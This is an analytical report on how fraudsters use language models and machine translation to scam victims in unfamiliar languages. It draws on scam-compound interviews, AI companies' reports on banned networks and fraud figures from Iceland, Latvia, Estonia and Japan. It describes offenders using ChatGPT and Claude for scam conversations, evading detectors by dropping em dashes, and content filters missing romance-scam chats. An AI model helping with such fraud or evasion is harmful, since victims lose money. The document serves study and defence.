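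Week-long conversations on this scale would be very expensive, but a test with single emails is feasible. An employer that already runs phishing exercises could send the same message in three versions, produced by older translation software, a language model and a native speaker. At about 1,060 people per version, the test would need some 3,200 employees, fewer than half as many as took part in the German trial. It would measure how much fluency raises the click rate, but not whether AI lets a fraudster keep up a romance for weeks in a language they don't speak.

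## Interviews and AI company reports: how offenders use machine translation now

People who worked in scam compounds describe using ChatGPT to chat with victims in languages the workers don't speak. Their accounts, and the reports AI companies publish after banning scammers, are the most direct evidence of how offenders use machine translation. This evidence is much better for learning what offenders use it for than for measuring how much difference it makes.

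### Accounts from inside scam compounds

Gressel and colleagues interviewed the 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. In late 2024 they added questions about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported that their operation used ChatGPT daily. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Thirty of the 34 mentioned using VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

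Workers pasted text into ChatGPT and copied the result into their chat with the victim. They routinely translated messages into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. They also had ChatGPT draft replies from the chat history and rewrite rough drafts or the output of other translation tools in a style such as "upper-class professional". Gressel and colleagues call a practice routine if at least 75% of the 34 interviewees described it. Fewer than 35% described trials of automation, such as one worker running several chats at once, or managers handing out tested prompts, including one for Spanish in "a warm affectionate tone".

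One worker told the interviewers, "I do not speak a single word English", and called ChatGPT "much better than google translate" because it could write in different emotional tones. This is a rare direct comparison with older translation software, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't show whether victims paid more often. The compound could probably have found an English speaker instead, as compounds did when they recruited Kenyans, so in this case ChatGPT may have widened the choice of workers more than the pool of victims.

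Each of the six languages has tens of millions of speakers, so speakers of some other languages are harder to find. Gressel and colleagues write that ChatGPT gave workers "native-level proficiency" in the six languages, but no native speakers judged the messages.

The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and accepted only people who were physically safe and well enough to talk. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. If the 34 were a random sample of people in the industry, we could be 95% confident that at least 90% of the industry worked in operations that used ChatGPT daily. But people found through the same charity may have left the same few compounds, and Gressel and colleagues do not report how many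 compounds the 34 came from. If there were eight, and everyone in a compound used the same tools, the interviews would amount to eight observations and the lower limit would fall to about 63%, even assuming the eight were typical. The sample also leaves out people who commit fraud by choice from a flat in Lagos or a call centre in Tirana.

The interviews began before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers did not ask the first 111 people the same questions about AI that they asked later interviewees. The answers about AI therefore cover only late 2024 and 2025, with no earlier baseline to show when compounds adopted ChatGPT or which languages they added afterwards.

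None of the insiders reported a romance scam run entirely by AI. The main reason scams weren't fully automated was that trafficked labour still cost less than paying a model's developer for every message. A worker who enters messages into an ordinary ChatGPT account for translation pays a flat fee or nothing, which probably explains why translation became routine while automation was still being tested.

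### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI can see what scammers type into ChatGPT, and since 2025 it has described several of the networks it has banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (June 2025) covers a task scam, which offers high pay for trivial work and then makes people pay to collect their earnings. The network, which probably worked from Cambodia, offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, while some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes.

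The group's members used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Chinese and English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Haitian Creole and Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They typically translated a target's message into Chinese, then translated their answer back. Translating incoming messages is better evidence of a language barrier than a finished message would be, because someone who needs the translation probably can't read the original. The first WhatsApp and Telegram messages, which could be the same for every target, did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The group apparently used templates for those messages and AI for the replies.

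This is the clearest case of offenders holding conversations in languages they didn't know, and speakers of some of those languages would be hard to hire in Cambodia. But OpenAI does not report whether the group had worked in those languages before. The group could also have used Google's free translator, which has covered Kinyarwanda since 2020, and Swahili and Haitian Creole for longer. The uplift is whatever ChatGPT added beyond that translator. It could be large in these low-resource languages, but nobody has measured it.

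We also don't know where most of the targets lived. The one text message that OpenAI traced went to British numbers. Haitian Creole speakers in Florida have more money to lose than those in Haiti, so the choice of languages doesn't necessarily mean that the group was targeting poor people. If it was, that would fit the prediction that scammers will pursue smaller sums when talking to victims costs less. In one message, the group asked for only £20 in cryptocurrency. Some of its "employees" demanded refunds, so at least a few people had paid.

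OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) described networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, and they mainly fitted AI into frauds they already knew how to run. One Cambodian network invited Americans to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen fake investors chatted about their profits. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it all at once. Translating a script takes less skill than answering a real person, and older software could have produced a rougher translation.

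The Nigerian group asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media advertisements. Nigerian offenders have mostly relied on English, so the group seems to have been trying to target Spanish or Portuguese speakers. But this was only a request for advice, and OpenAI does not report what language the advertisements were in, whether they ran or whether anyone replied.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a romance and task scam from Cambodia aimed at Indonesian men. Advertisements for a dating service called "Klub Romantis" led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram, where automated messages also continued, and pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200 (OpenAI gives $12,000, apparently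 by mistake).

The centre already employed Indonesian speakers, and some of the ChatGPT translation was between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. The language barrier it lowered was therefore partly inside the business, not just between a Chinese-led group and Indonesian victims. Without ChatGPT, the group might have needed bilingual managers, so it probably gained more from cheaper management than from new victims.

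Another Cambodian network in the same report posed as American law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. It used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its targets, and asked for replies in "American English" or in a lawyer's style. These translations did reach victims, but they were in English, and fraud groups could already hire English speakers.

The February report also gives reason to doubt that the quality of the text matters most. Some AI-written posts by political influence campaigns got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, largely because of which accounts posted them. In the Indonesian scam, OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, but it fits the theory that fluent text alone doesn't give offenders people to contact.

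The most recent case is a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) reported that the network ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. Its members translated messages to targets and between staff, but OpenAI does not name the languages. They used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and visas included, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. The network was still recruiting people to chat with targets, so it had evidently not replaced them with software.

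The scammers' own messages suggest that the Poipet network dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. They also suggest that the Indonesian scam dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and workers with quotas have reason to exaggerate to their managers. None of the cases includes the number of people who ignored a message, so we can't calculate a success rate.

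### How scammers come to a company's notice

The published cases are not a random sample of scammers who use ChatGPT. The Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. An OpenAI investigator happened to receive texts from two other networks, one on a British number and the other in a bulk mailing to American numbers. If chance contacts like these help OpenAI find networks, it will more easily find those that write to English speakers than those that write only to Finns.

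Translation is also hard to recognise as abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts it in a "gray zone", where the same request could come from a scammer or an ordinary user. Romance scams are especially hard to spot because most of the conversation is friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through each of three commercial content filters. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, each time because of a harmless sentence. AI companies have other ways to catch scammers, such as links between accounts, but a small group that only translates affectionate messages may never attract attention.

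OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, including spies and propagandists. That number mainly reflects how many investigations the company finished and chose to publish. A new language in its reports could mean that scammers have started using it or that investigators have started looking for it.

### Reports from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

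Other companies report similar uses but name fewer languages. Anthropic (2025) found a Telegram bot that sold AI tools to romance scammers. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, was mostly in Chinese, and offered support in several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea. It advertised Anthropic's model Claude as having "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). Anthropic thinks the bot let people write persuasively in languages that weren't their own, without the usual mistakes. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of users how many wrote in Japanese or Korean, or how many targets paid.

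Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation. A Chinese company built more than 20 dating apps for American users and filled them with fake profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users. That is an average of at most about 94 messages per user. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the company paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. Another model suggested three replies for these workers to choose from.

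This case shows that some offenders had found it worthwhile to automate conversation by 2026, although insiders in the compounds had said a year or so earlier that labour was cheaper. The two operations are only loosely comparable, because the apps charged users for messages and matches and did not have to persuade them to make a large investment. The company also bought access to Claude through resellers, so its costs may have differed from the official price. Anthropic does not say which languages the apps' operators worked in. It warns that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse", so we can't infer from them how common such automation is.

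Anthropic sets out to measure uplift, but for the dating apps it reports only the scale of the operation with AI. Without AI, the company running the apps might have hired several hundred people to write the messages, run fewer apps or given up on American users, and the uplift would be different in each case.

Google and Microsoft are less specific about languages. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers use AI to save time in social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used* quotes Google as saying that attackers can now imitate a target's "local language", but gives no example. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) warns of phishing in local languages in Africa without naming any. It also cites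 a rise in losses from African cybercrime from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and in victims from 35,000 to 87,000. Losses per victim barely changed, at about $5,500, so nearly all of the increase came from the number of victims. AI could have helped offenders reach more people, but arrests also rose in 19 countries, and police who make more arrests usually find more victims.

According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, Microsoft also says that AI-written phishing gets 4.5 times as many clicks as conventional phishing. Microsoft's click rates match those in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, but its comparison leaves out that study's emails by human experts, which did as well as the AI's.

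### How much spam AI writes

Company reports cover only the accounts each company catches. Researchers can instead examine the messages offenders send and estimate how many AI wrote. The study that found AI had generated at least 51% of spam by April 2025 also estimated that AI had generated at least 14% of business email fraud messages. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago conducted the study with the email security company Barracuda.

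For Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), researchers trained a detector to tell AI-written emails from human ones and ran it on emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they counted any of those emails that the detector flagged as false alarms. This gave them a false-alarm rate for real spam, which differs a lot from the essays and news articles that people often use to test detectors.

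A detector's raw count needs correcting for both kinds of error. If it flags a share q of all emails, catches a share s of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then the true share written by AI is

(q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 31% of English emails, catches 60% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. The true share of AI-written emails is then (31 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 50%. Suppose it also flags 31% of emails in another language. If it still catches 60% of the AI-written ones there but wrongly flags 10% of the human ones, the true share is 42%. If it still wrongly flags 2% but catches only 40%, the true share is 76%. Researchers therefore can't apply error rates from English to Finnish or Swahili, which have less text for training a detector.

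Detectors can also mistake English by non-native speakers for AI text. Many look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words and phrases. Old spam is a good safeguard against this, because much of it also came from non-native speakers. The same approach would work in other languages if researchers had enough spam in each one from before November 2022. They would also have to distinguish text produced by language models from text produced by older translation software, which offenders have used for years, because a detector that treats all machine-translated text as AI would count both.

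Changes in the AI share of spam over time are more informative than a single percentage, but they don't necessarily show how many offenders switched to AI. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the share rose steadily from November 2022, jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024. A few large senders could have caused the jump, because each can send millions of emails. Offenders also use AI to produce many versions of the same message. Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals* says they appear to test which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks.

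The share of AI-written text also can't show whether scammers are using AI to improve messages in a language they already know or to write in a new one. An American who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email and a Chinese speaker who asks it to translate one may both produce text that a detector flags. Asaf Cidon of Columbia, who co-wrote the study, told Digital Terminal that researchers see the attack but "don't know how it was generated". Nobody outside the messaging companies can run a detector on private WhatsApp chats, where scammers have to write the most. Scammers may also learn to avoid detection. OpenAI reported that one Cambodian network asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI.

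### Figures that AI companies could publish

AI companies can see both the language a scammer starts from and the one the scammer asks for, which researchers can't learn from spam. The companies could publish how many accounts they ban for scams each month by language pair, along with the total number of accounts that translate between the same two languages. The table uses only invented figures to show why that total is needed as a denominator.

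| Language pair | Month | Banned scam accounts | All accounts translating the pair | Banned per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | January | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 5 |
| Chinese–English | June | 3,000 | 6,000,000 | 5 |
| Chinese–Finnish | January | 4 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Chinese–Finnish | June | 24 | 24,000 | 10 |

In June, the company bans 1,000 more accounts that use Chinese and English, but only because more people use the service. It bans 20 more that use Chinese and Finnish, even though scammers have become five times as common among those users. A report that described only the largest networks would probably miss that increase.

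Three further details would make such counts much more useful. Companies should report the month when an account first worked on a scam rather than the month of the ban, because they often ban a whole network at once. The share of translations into the scammer's own language would help show how many scammers can't read what their targets write. Companies should also state how they found the accounts and when they changed their methods, since a new detector for scams in Japanese could make it look as if those scams had surged.

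AI companies already publish some figures of this type. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over about a year. Anthropic reported that 67.3% of them, about 560, had used AI to write malware. Breaking down scam accounts by language would take the same kind of work.

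OpenAI also seems to have an estimate of how often scammers use ChatGPT. It says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "millions of times a month", up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. If "millions" means at least two million, scammers use ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI does not explain what counts as one use, so this figure can't be compared with a number of accounts or victims.

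Publishing very small counts could alert a scam group that the company had found it, so companies might combine several months or give a range for rare languages. The counts would also miss offenders who stop using a company's models. The dating-app company used models from several developers, and Gressel and colleagues found that some syndicates build their own translation systems with language models. If a group runs an open model on its own computers, no AI company sees what it translates. Bans for Chinese–Finnish translation could therefore fall while fraud against Finns increased.

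Data on money would still be missing. WhatsApp and Telegram can see how many people a scammer's account contacts and how many reply, and banks can see some of the payments. If AI companies shared the dates and languages of banned accounts with these platforms and banks, as OpenAI already shares leads with WhatsApp, the platforms and banks could estimate success rates by language. But even a complete record of what offenders did with AI would not show what they would have done with a free translator or a hired speaker instead.

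## Regional trends: countries where the language barrier fell

AI companies see only the offenders who use their models, while national fraud figures include any offender a victim reports. If fluency matters, fraud should jump in a country soon after offenders start to write or speak its language well. Officials, banks and security companies have said that offenders' language improved in Iceland, Latvia, Estonia and Japan, and fraud rose in all four. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of better language from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Even where better language was the cause, offenders may have used older translation software or hired people who knew the language.

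### Iceland, 2018–19: better translation and freer transfers

Icelandic has only about 400,000 speakers. The Daily Herald's *Isolated Iceland newly vulnerable to computer scams*, an Associated Press story from November 2019, reports a sudden rise in online fraud against them. Landsbankinn, a large Icelandic bank, had about six times as many cases in 2019 as in 2018. Police estimated that foreign scammers had taken $13 million over the previous 12 months, and the energy company HS Orka alone had recently lost $1.5 million. In many cases, scammers posed by email as a company's chief executive or a club's manager and asked for a quick payment.

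Translation software had just improved. Google had offered Icelandic since 2009, but early translations were so unreliable that the word for "youth" came out as "Youtube". In May 2018, Microsoft launched what it called the first public neural translation system for Icelandic (Microsoft, 2018). Neural systems learn to translate from large numbers of examples, but few existed in Icelandic, so Microsoft had an early version translate ordinary text and trained the final version on the results.

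The best evidence that scammers used translation software comes from their emails. The police detective Dadi Gunnarsson said the emails contained mistakes that Google Translate makes, such as odd capital letters and word order, but read "remarkably well". These mistakes are stronger evidence than perfect Icelandic would be, because a hired speaker could also have written that. The manager of the Icelandic Youth Association, which warns its member clubs about such emails, said the trick stayed the same while the language kept getting better.

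The main rival explanation is that stolen money had become easier to send abroad. Iceland restricted transfers out of the country after the 2008 financial crisis. The Central Bank of Iceland's *New Rules on Foreign Exchange* (2017) explains that most people and companies were effectively free of the restrictions from the start of 2017. Nearly all the remaining limits ended on 14 March that year, 14 months before Microsoft's launch. The Associated Press understated this gap when it reported that translation became good enough just months after the government lifted the limits.

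Banks could therefore send money abroad throughout 2018 and 2019, so the end of the limits can't explain the sixfold rise between those years unless scammers took a long time to notice. Ending the limits may still have been necessary, since scammers abroad needed a way to get the money out.

Some of the fraud did not need Icelandic. The fish merchant Kristján Ásgeirsson lost $68,000 after someone broke into his mailbox and posed as an American business partner, with whom he presumably corresponded in English. Neither Landsbankinn nor the police gave separate figures for fraud in English, so that fraud may also have risen sixfold, in which case translation was not the main cause.

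Good Icelandic in scams did not always come from software. In October 2018, thousands of Icelanders received an email that claimed to be from the police and summoned them for questioning. According to Cyren, a security company, the email linked to a near-perfect copy of the police website, which rejected false national identity numbers and showed victims their own names. The site then gave them a file that secretly recorded what they typed. Police called it the largest cyberattack the country had seen. They suspected a local because of the text and because the attacker had data from Icelandic registers.

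Iceland is still the clearest of the four cases in which software lowered a language barrier, and the change came in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Any estimate of how much language models help fraud in Icelandic therefore has to use the scam emails of 2019, which were already in passable Icelandic, as its baseline.

Later figures show no obvious jump in Icelandic losses. Landsbankinn's *Five real-life fraud stories* (2025) reports that by late May 2025 the bank had received more fraud notifications than in all of 2024, itself a record year, but that losses had not grown in line with them. The Icelandic Police's *Police warn of repeated attempts at fraud* (2025) puts losses in the capital region at about ISK 100 million over two and a half months. At that pace, a year's losses would be less than $4 million, well below the $13 million of 2018–19, although the newer figure covers only one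 police district. Language models may have increased the number of attempts while banks and customers became better at stopping them.

Icelandic also gave less protection against phone fraud than one might expect. Landsbankinn (2024) warned of callers with Icelandic numbers who spoke no Icelandic but still persuaded people to install software that gave the callers full control of their devices. In 2025, an English-speaking caller who claimed to work for Microsoft took ISK 3 million from one customer. Many Icelanders speak good English, so the language barrier only kept out some kinds of fraud.

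### Latvia: fluent callers since late 2022

Kätlin Kukk, who heads fraud prevention at the bank SEB in neighbouring Estonia, says in ERR News' *SEB* that scam calls in perfect Latvian have been spreading in Latvia since late 2022. People almost certainly made the early calls, because no widely available software could then hold a convincing phone conversation in Latvian. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but at the time it could only read and write text.

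BB.LV's *Consciously went to Ukraine to deceive residents of Latvia* reports that police arrested 12 Latvian citizens in December 2025 who worked for a network of call centres in Dnipro, Kyiv and Ivano-Frankivsk. They phoned people in Latvia and spoke Latvian, and their pay rose with the amount they stole. The network took over €10 million from more than 400 victims across Europe, including more than €2 million from Latvians. The Latvian losses amount to more than €165,000 for each Latvian citizen arrested. Even if other Latvian callers escaped arrest, the network could have paid its Latvian speakers very well and still made a large profit.

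Reported fraud losses in Latvia rose by nearly half, from €16 million in 2024 to €23.8 million in 2025, according to police figures in BB.LV's *Minus 24 million euros*. Because these figures start more than a year after scammers began calling in fluent Latvian, they can't show how much fraud rose when those calls began. Measuring that would require losses from 2021 to 2023, counted in the same way.

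They are more useful for showing where the money went. The table's figure for phone calls is the total minus the other kinds of fraud.

| Kind of fraud in Latvia, 2025 | Reported losses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | €13.2 million | 55% |
| Investment fraud | €6.7 million | 28% |
| Text messages, phishing emails, fake invoices and romance fraud | €2.5 million | 11% |
| Other | €1.4 million | 6% |

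Language models could help most with the frauds in the third row, which offenders can carry out mainly in writing. Even if all €2.5 million of these losses were new in 2025 and AI caused every one, they would explain only about a third of the €7.8 million increase. AI could also have contributed to investment fraud, in which victims typically respond to an advertisement with a fake success story and then hear from a "broker". A language model can write the advertisement, but the broker has to win the victim's trust over a long period.

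Losses have levelled off in 2026. Daily Baltic's *Scammers exploit holiday rush as losses top €18 million* (2026) reports just over €18 million stolen in the first ten months, compared with an average of €19.8 million for ten months of 2025. The fraudsters also follow local news. After officials urged people in late September to register for cancer screening on a website called Datamed, copies of the site soon appeared, and anyone who logged in to one through their bank gave the fraudsters access to their account. A language model could help foreign fraudsters keep up with Latvian news, but a Latvian working with them in Dnipro could do the same.

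The average loss per victim may have grown. Daily Baltic's *Phone scammers steal nearly €2 million from Latvians in October* (2026) reports 118 cases with losses in 27 days, averaging about €16,400 each, compared with about €7,500 in 2025. One month is a short period, and the police may have counted different kinds of fraud, but a rise would not fit the prediction that smaller sums become worth pursuing when conversations cost less.

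### Estonia, 2025: from Russian to Estonian

Estonia's information system authority (RIA) has made the strongest official claim that a language barrier fell. RIA's *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros* describes the barrier collapsing in 2025, when losses tripled to €29 million. Until then, people could often recognise a scam by its poor Estonian or because the caller spoke Russian. In The Baltic Times' *SEB successfully stopped over half of all fraud attempts in 2025* (2026), Kukk also dates the change to 2025 and says earlier calls had been mostly in Russian, which excluded Estonians who don't speak it.

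Jaagup Toompuu, who runs the Estonian police's fraud centre, also says that fraudsters mainly targeted Russian speakers in 2022 but were targeting the whole population by early 2025. His account comes from *Украинские мошеннические кол-центры возобновили работу* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Lenta.ru of an interview he gave to a Ukrainian newspaper.

The size of the increase depends on the source and the types of fraud it counts. ERR News' *Bank fraud on the rise in Estonia with €6.1 million stolen* (2025) covers a narrower category, in which criminals usually pose as bank employees.

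| Source | What it covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA | All fraud | about €10 million | €29 million |
| Toompuu, in Lenta.ru | Fraud by Ukrainian call centres | €15 million | €34 million |
| ERR News | Bank fraud | €2.3 million | €6.1 million in eight months |
| SEB, in The Baltic Times | Losses of SEB's own clients | Not given | 10% more than in 2024 |

Toompuu's figure for one source of fraud is higher than RIA's total for all fraud, so at least one figure must be wrong or out of date. Both series show national losses more than doubled.

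SEB's clients lost only 10% more, and 15% fewer of them became victims. The bank credits a new monitoring system that stopped more than half of all fraud attempts. If scammers phoned SEB's clients in the same fluent Estonian they used with everyone else, the national increase depended on both the language of the calls and how well banks checked payments.

A few large thefts from businesses also affect the total. The machinery maker Hekotek lost more than €1 million after fraudsters phoned its chief financial officer and made 52 transfers in two hours. SEB found that phone scams cost its business customers €42,000 on average, compared with €7,100 for private individuals. The bank says many companies set no limit on online payments. Fluent Estonian probably helped callers reach finance staff, but a payment limit could have prevented much of the loss.

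### Who made the Estonian calls

Viktor Tkatšenko, who works on money laundering at Citadele Bank, told ERR News that fraudsters increasingly speak Estonian and use AI to appear credible. He did not say what the AI did or whether frauds that used it took more money. RIA reports in its yearbook that foreign call centres recruited Estonian speakers and that a single scam often involved two or three of them, while offenders used AI for phishing emails, text messages and websites.

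BB.LV's *Consciously deceiving their own* describes how journalists investigated this recruitment by answering a Telegram advertisement for people with good Estonian or Lithuanian to work in Uzhhorod, in western Ukraine. The advertisement promised free flights, a bonus on arrival and up to €5,000 a week. The recruiter interviewed the journalists on WhatsApp and made it clear that there would be no contract. Recruiters offered basic pay of $1,600, free housing and 10% of what the worker brought in, and claimed that at least seven Estonian speakers already worked there.

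If the $1,600 is monthly, it is well above the €800 that call centres in Tirana paid people who spoke larger languages such as German and Spanish. This is consistent with the theory that speakers who are hard to find are paid more, although the $1,600 is only what a recruiter promised. Even at that rate, seven speakers would cost only about $134,000 a year before commission, very little compared with national losses of €29 million. Fraudsters could therefore have overcome the language barrier earlier without any new technology. Perhaps they still had enough Russian speakers to defraud, or perhaps managers decided to try Estonian after profiting from Latvian calls.

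Losses in Estonia stayed high in the first half of 2026, when police received 1,816 reports of phone and internet fraud, with losses of €13.2 million (Tähismaa, 2026, *Kelmid petsid Eesti elanikelt poole aastaga välja 13,2 miljonit eurot*). More than half involved a series of phone calls. For example, one caller says that a parcel from a court is waiting, and a few minutes later another claims to be from the bank's security department.

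Toompuu said that Estonian police then recorded no scam calls from the beginning of August until 15 or 16 September, when calls in Estonian started again, very probably from the same Ukrainian groups. SC Media's *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reported in mid-August on a Ukrainian police operation with 411 searches. Lenta.ru's *В Эстонии заметили одну деталь после закрытия кол-центров на Украине* (2026) cites the Estonian newspaper Postimees as saying that reports to the police fell sharply.

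This pause is the best evidence on whether people or AI made the calls. Fraudsters running AI callers on rented servers could have carried on from anywhere, but these calls depended on particular offices. Those offices could have housed an automated system, but the police seized 1,794 workstations and 1,346 phones, which suggests a large human staff. The police named only 26 suspects, so most of the staff were probably free to work elsewhere. That may be why the calls returned so quickly and were still in Estonian.

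One countermeasure also makes most sense against human callers. In ERR News' *Scammers stay one step ahead of state and businesses*, the telecoms company Telia says it uses a robot to answer suspected scam calls so that the caller takes longer to reach the next victim. This would achieve much less against software that could make thousands of calls at once.

A single phone scam network can also harm many people in a country as small as Estonia. Prosecutors there identified nearly 500 people whom one network may have harmed, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonian phone scam victims may receive compensation this year* (2026). National losses could therefore rise or fall sharply because one or two groups changed their plans, even if the technology stayed the same.

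### Written fraud in Estonian

AI is more likely to have affected written fraud. RIA registered 3,314 cybersecurity incidents with an impact in 2023, 6,515 in 2024 and 10,185 in 2025. Fraud and phishing made up 72% of the 2025 total. Incidents nearly doubled in 2024, before the wave of fluent calls, as we would expect if software could write fluent Estonian before it could speak it. However, the totals also include incidents other than fraud, such as broken services, and better detection would also increase them.

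In 2022, someone posing by email as the director of the Estonian Traditional Music Centre persuaded its accountant to make three payments worth almost €73,000. The centre recovered only one of them. RIA does not report what language the emails were in or how the sender wrote them, but ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so the fraudster most likely did not use it.

The one clear example of AI in Estonian investment fraud is a deepfake video, described by RIA, in which President Alar Karis seemed to promote a state investment platform that paid €870 a week. People in Estonia lost nearly €6 million to investment scams in 2025, but RIA does not link any particular loss to the video. In several of RIA's other examples, victims responded to an advertisement and then dealt with a person who claimed to be a broker.

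### What separate figures for Russian and Estonian speakers would show

Latvia is a rough comparison for Estonia because fluent callers had already been phoning Latvians for two years by 2025. If Estonian losses had grown at the Latvian rate of nearly 50% that year, they would have reached about €14 million instead of €29 million. The extra €15 million may be due to the arrival of fluent calls in Estonian, but also to anything else that affected only Estonia, such as the theft from Hekotek or weaker checks at some banks. With Toompuu's figures, the extra amount would be about €12 million.

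A comparison within Estonia would be more convincing. Many people there speak Russian as their first language, and callers could already talk to them easily. Russian and Estonian speakers share the same banks, phone companies and police. If losses rose because callers learned Estonian, they should have risen much more among Estonian speakers. The table below divides national losses of €10 million in 2024 and €29 million in 2025 between the two groups, but the split in every row is invented.

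| What happened | Losses of Russian speakers | Losses of Estonian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Callers gained a new language | €7 million → €8 million | €3 million → €21 million |
| Fraud rose equally for everyone | €7 million → €20 million | €3 million → €9 million |
| Callers moved from one group to the other and found richer victims | €7 million → €3 million | €3 million → €26 million |

The national total is the same in all three rows, so we can't use it to determine which is right. In the second row, the cause would be something that affected both groups, such as cheaper phone numbers or a better script. In the third, the new language still matters, but part of the increase among Estonian speakers replaced fraud against Russian speakers.

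Police would have to record both the language of the call and the victim's first language, because many older Estonians understand Russian. They would also have to separate calls from written messages. If losses from both rose only among Estonian speakers, police still couldn't tell how much of the rise came from software and how much from recruits. If only phone losses rose, recruits would be the likelier explanation, at least for 2025.

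The shift may not be permanent. An official at the finance ministry told ERR News that scammers were again often targeting older people and Russian speakers, and that many had gone back to collecting cash. Kukk has noted that job advertisements for the couriers who collect it are all in Russian. If fraudsters recruit couriers more easily among Russian speakers, the couriers' language may influence which victims they choose, even if the callers speak Estonian well.

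### Japan, 2025: one company's email data and one phishing kit

The Japanese case concerns emails rather than calls, so AI is a more plausible cause. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* reports figures for May 2025 from Proofpoint, the email security company whose chief strategy officer credited language models with opening Japan to phishing. Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide that month. Of the 240 million with data about the sender, 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers.

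The 81.4% represents about 195 million emails aimed at Japan. Another 530 million emails had no usable data on their targets and could have gone to people anywhere, so Japan's share of the total could have been as low as 25% or as high as 94%. Senders who leave usable data may also differ from those who don't. If most emails with such data came from the same few campaigns, the 81.4% would mainly reflect those campaigns' choice of target.

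Yukimi Sota of Proofpoint Japan says that scam emails were once easy to spot by their unnatural wording and that generative AI has removed this barrier. The timing only partly supports this. According to Proofpoint, scam emails began to increase sharply around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. They remained between 100 million and 200 million a month until 2025, when they rose above 500 million. Language models could write good Japanese well before 2025, so something else must help explain the timing of the jump.

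A new phishing kit is a strong candidate explanation. Sota says that most scam emails aimed at Japan used a single Chinese-language crime program. Sota does not name it, but it is probably CoGUI, the kit behind the fake Amazon and Rakuten messages that The Record described. The kit's maker needed good Japanese only once, and may have got it from a language model, a Japanese speaker or a genuine Amazon email. Using a language model to write one reusable template would save very little compared with the cost of sending hundreds of millions of emails.

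The number of these emails also plunged around the Lunar New Year, from late January to early February. This suggests that people who celebrate the holiday ran much of the operation and that the campaigns needed them at work. Like the pause in Estonian calls, the drop is evidence of who was behind the fraud but not of how they wrote their messages. Sota thinks the scale and sophistication raise the possibility of a foreign government's involvement, but a holiday break is equally compatible with an ordinary criminal business.

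The emails' content suggests another possible cause. Many impersonated securities firms and linked to fake websites that collected passwords, which let criminals take over the victims' accounts. If criminals had found a new way to make money from these accounts, they would have had a reason to send far more emails to Japan even if their Japanese had not improved.

Proofpoint says it analyses about a quarter of the world's email, but the sample isn't random. If the company gained many Japanese customers, its figures would show more Japanese phishing even if the true amount stayed the same. The figures also measure emails sent, not people deceived or money lost. Monthly figures from Japan's police or its anti-phishing council would provide a check independent of Proofpoint's customer base, though they depend on what people report.

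Two comparisons would help separate the effect of AI from that of the kit. If language models were the main cause, phishing in Japanese should also have increased among criminals who did not use the kit. If the kit was the main cause, messages sent with it should have been about as successful whether their text came from a genuine company email or a language model. Proofpoint may have enough data for the first comparison, but the second would require knowing how many recipients gave up their passwords.

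### How the four cases compare

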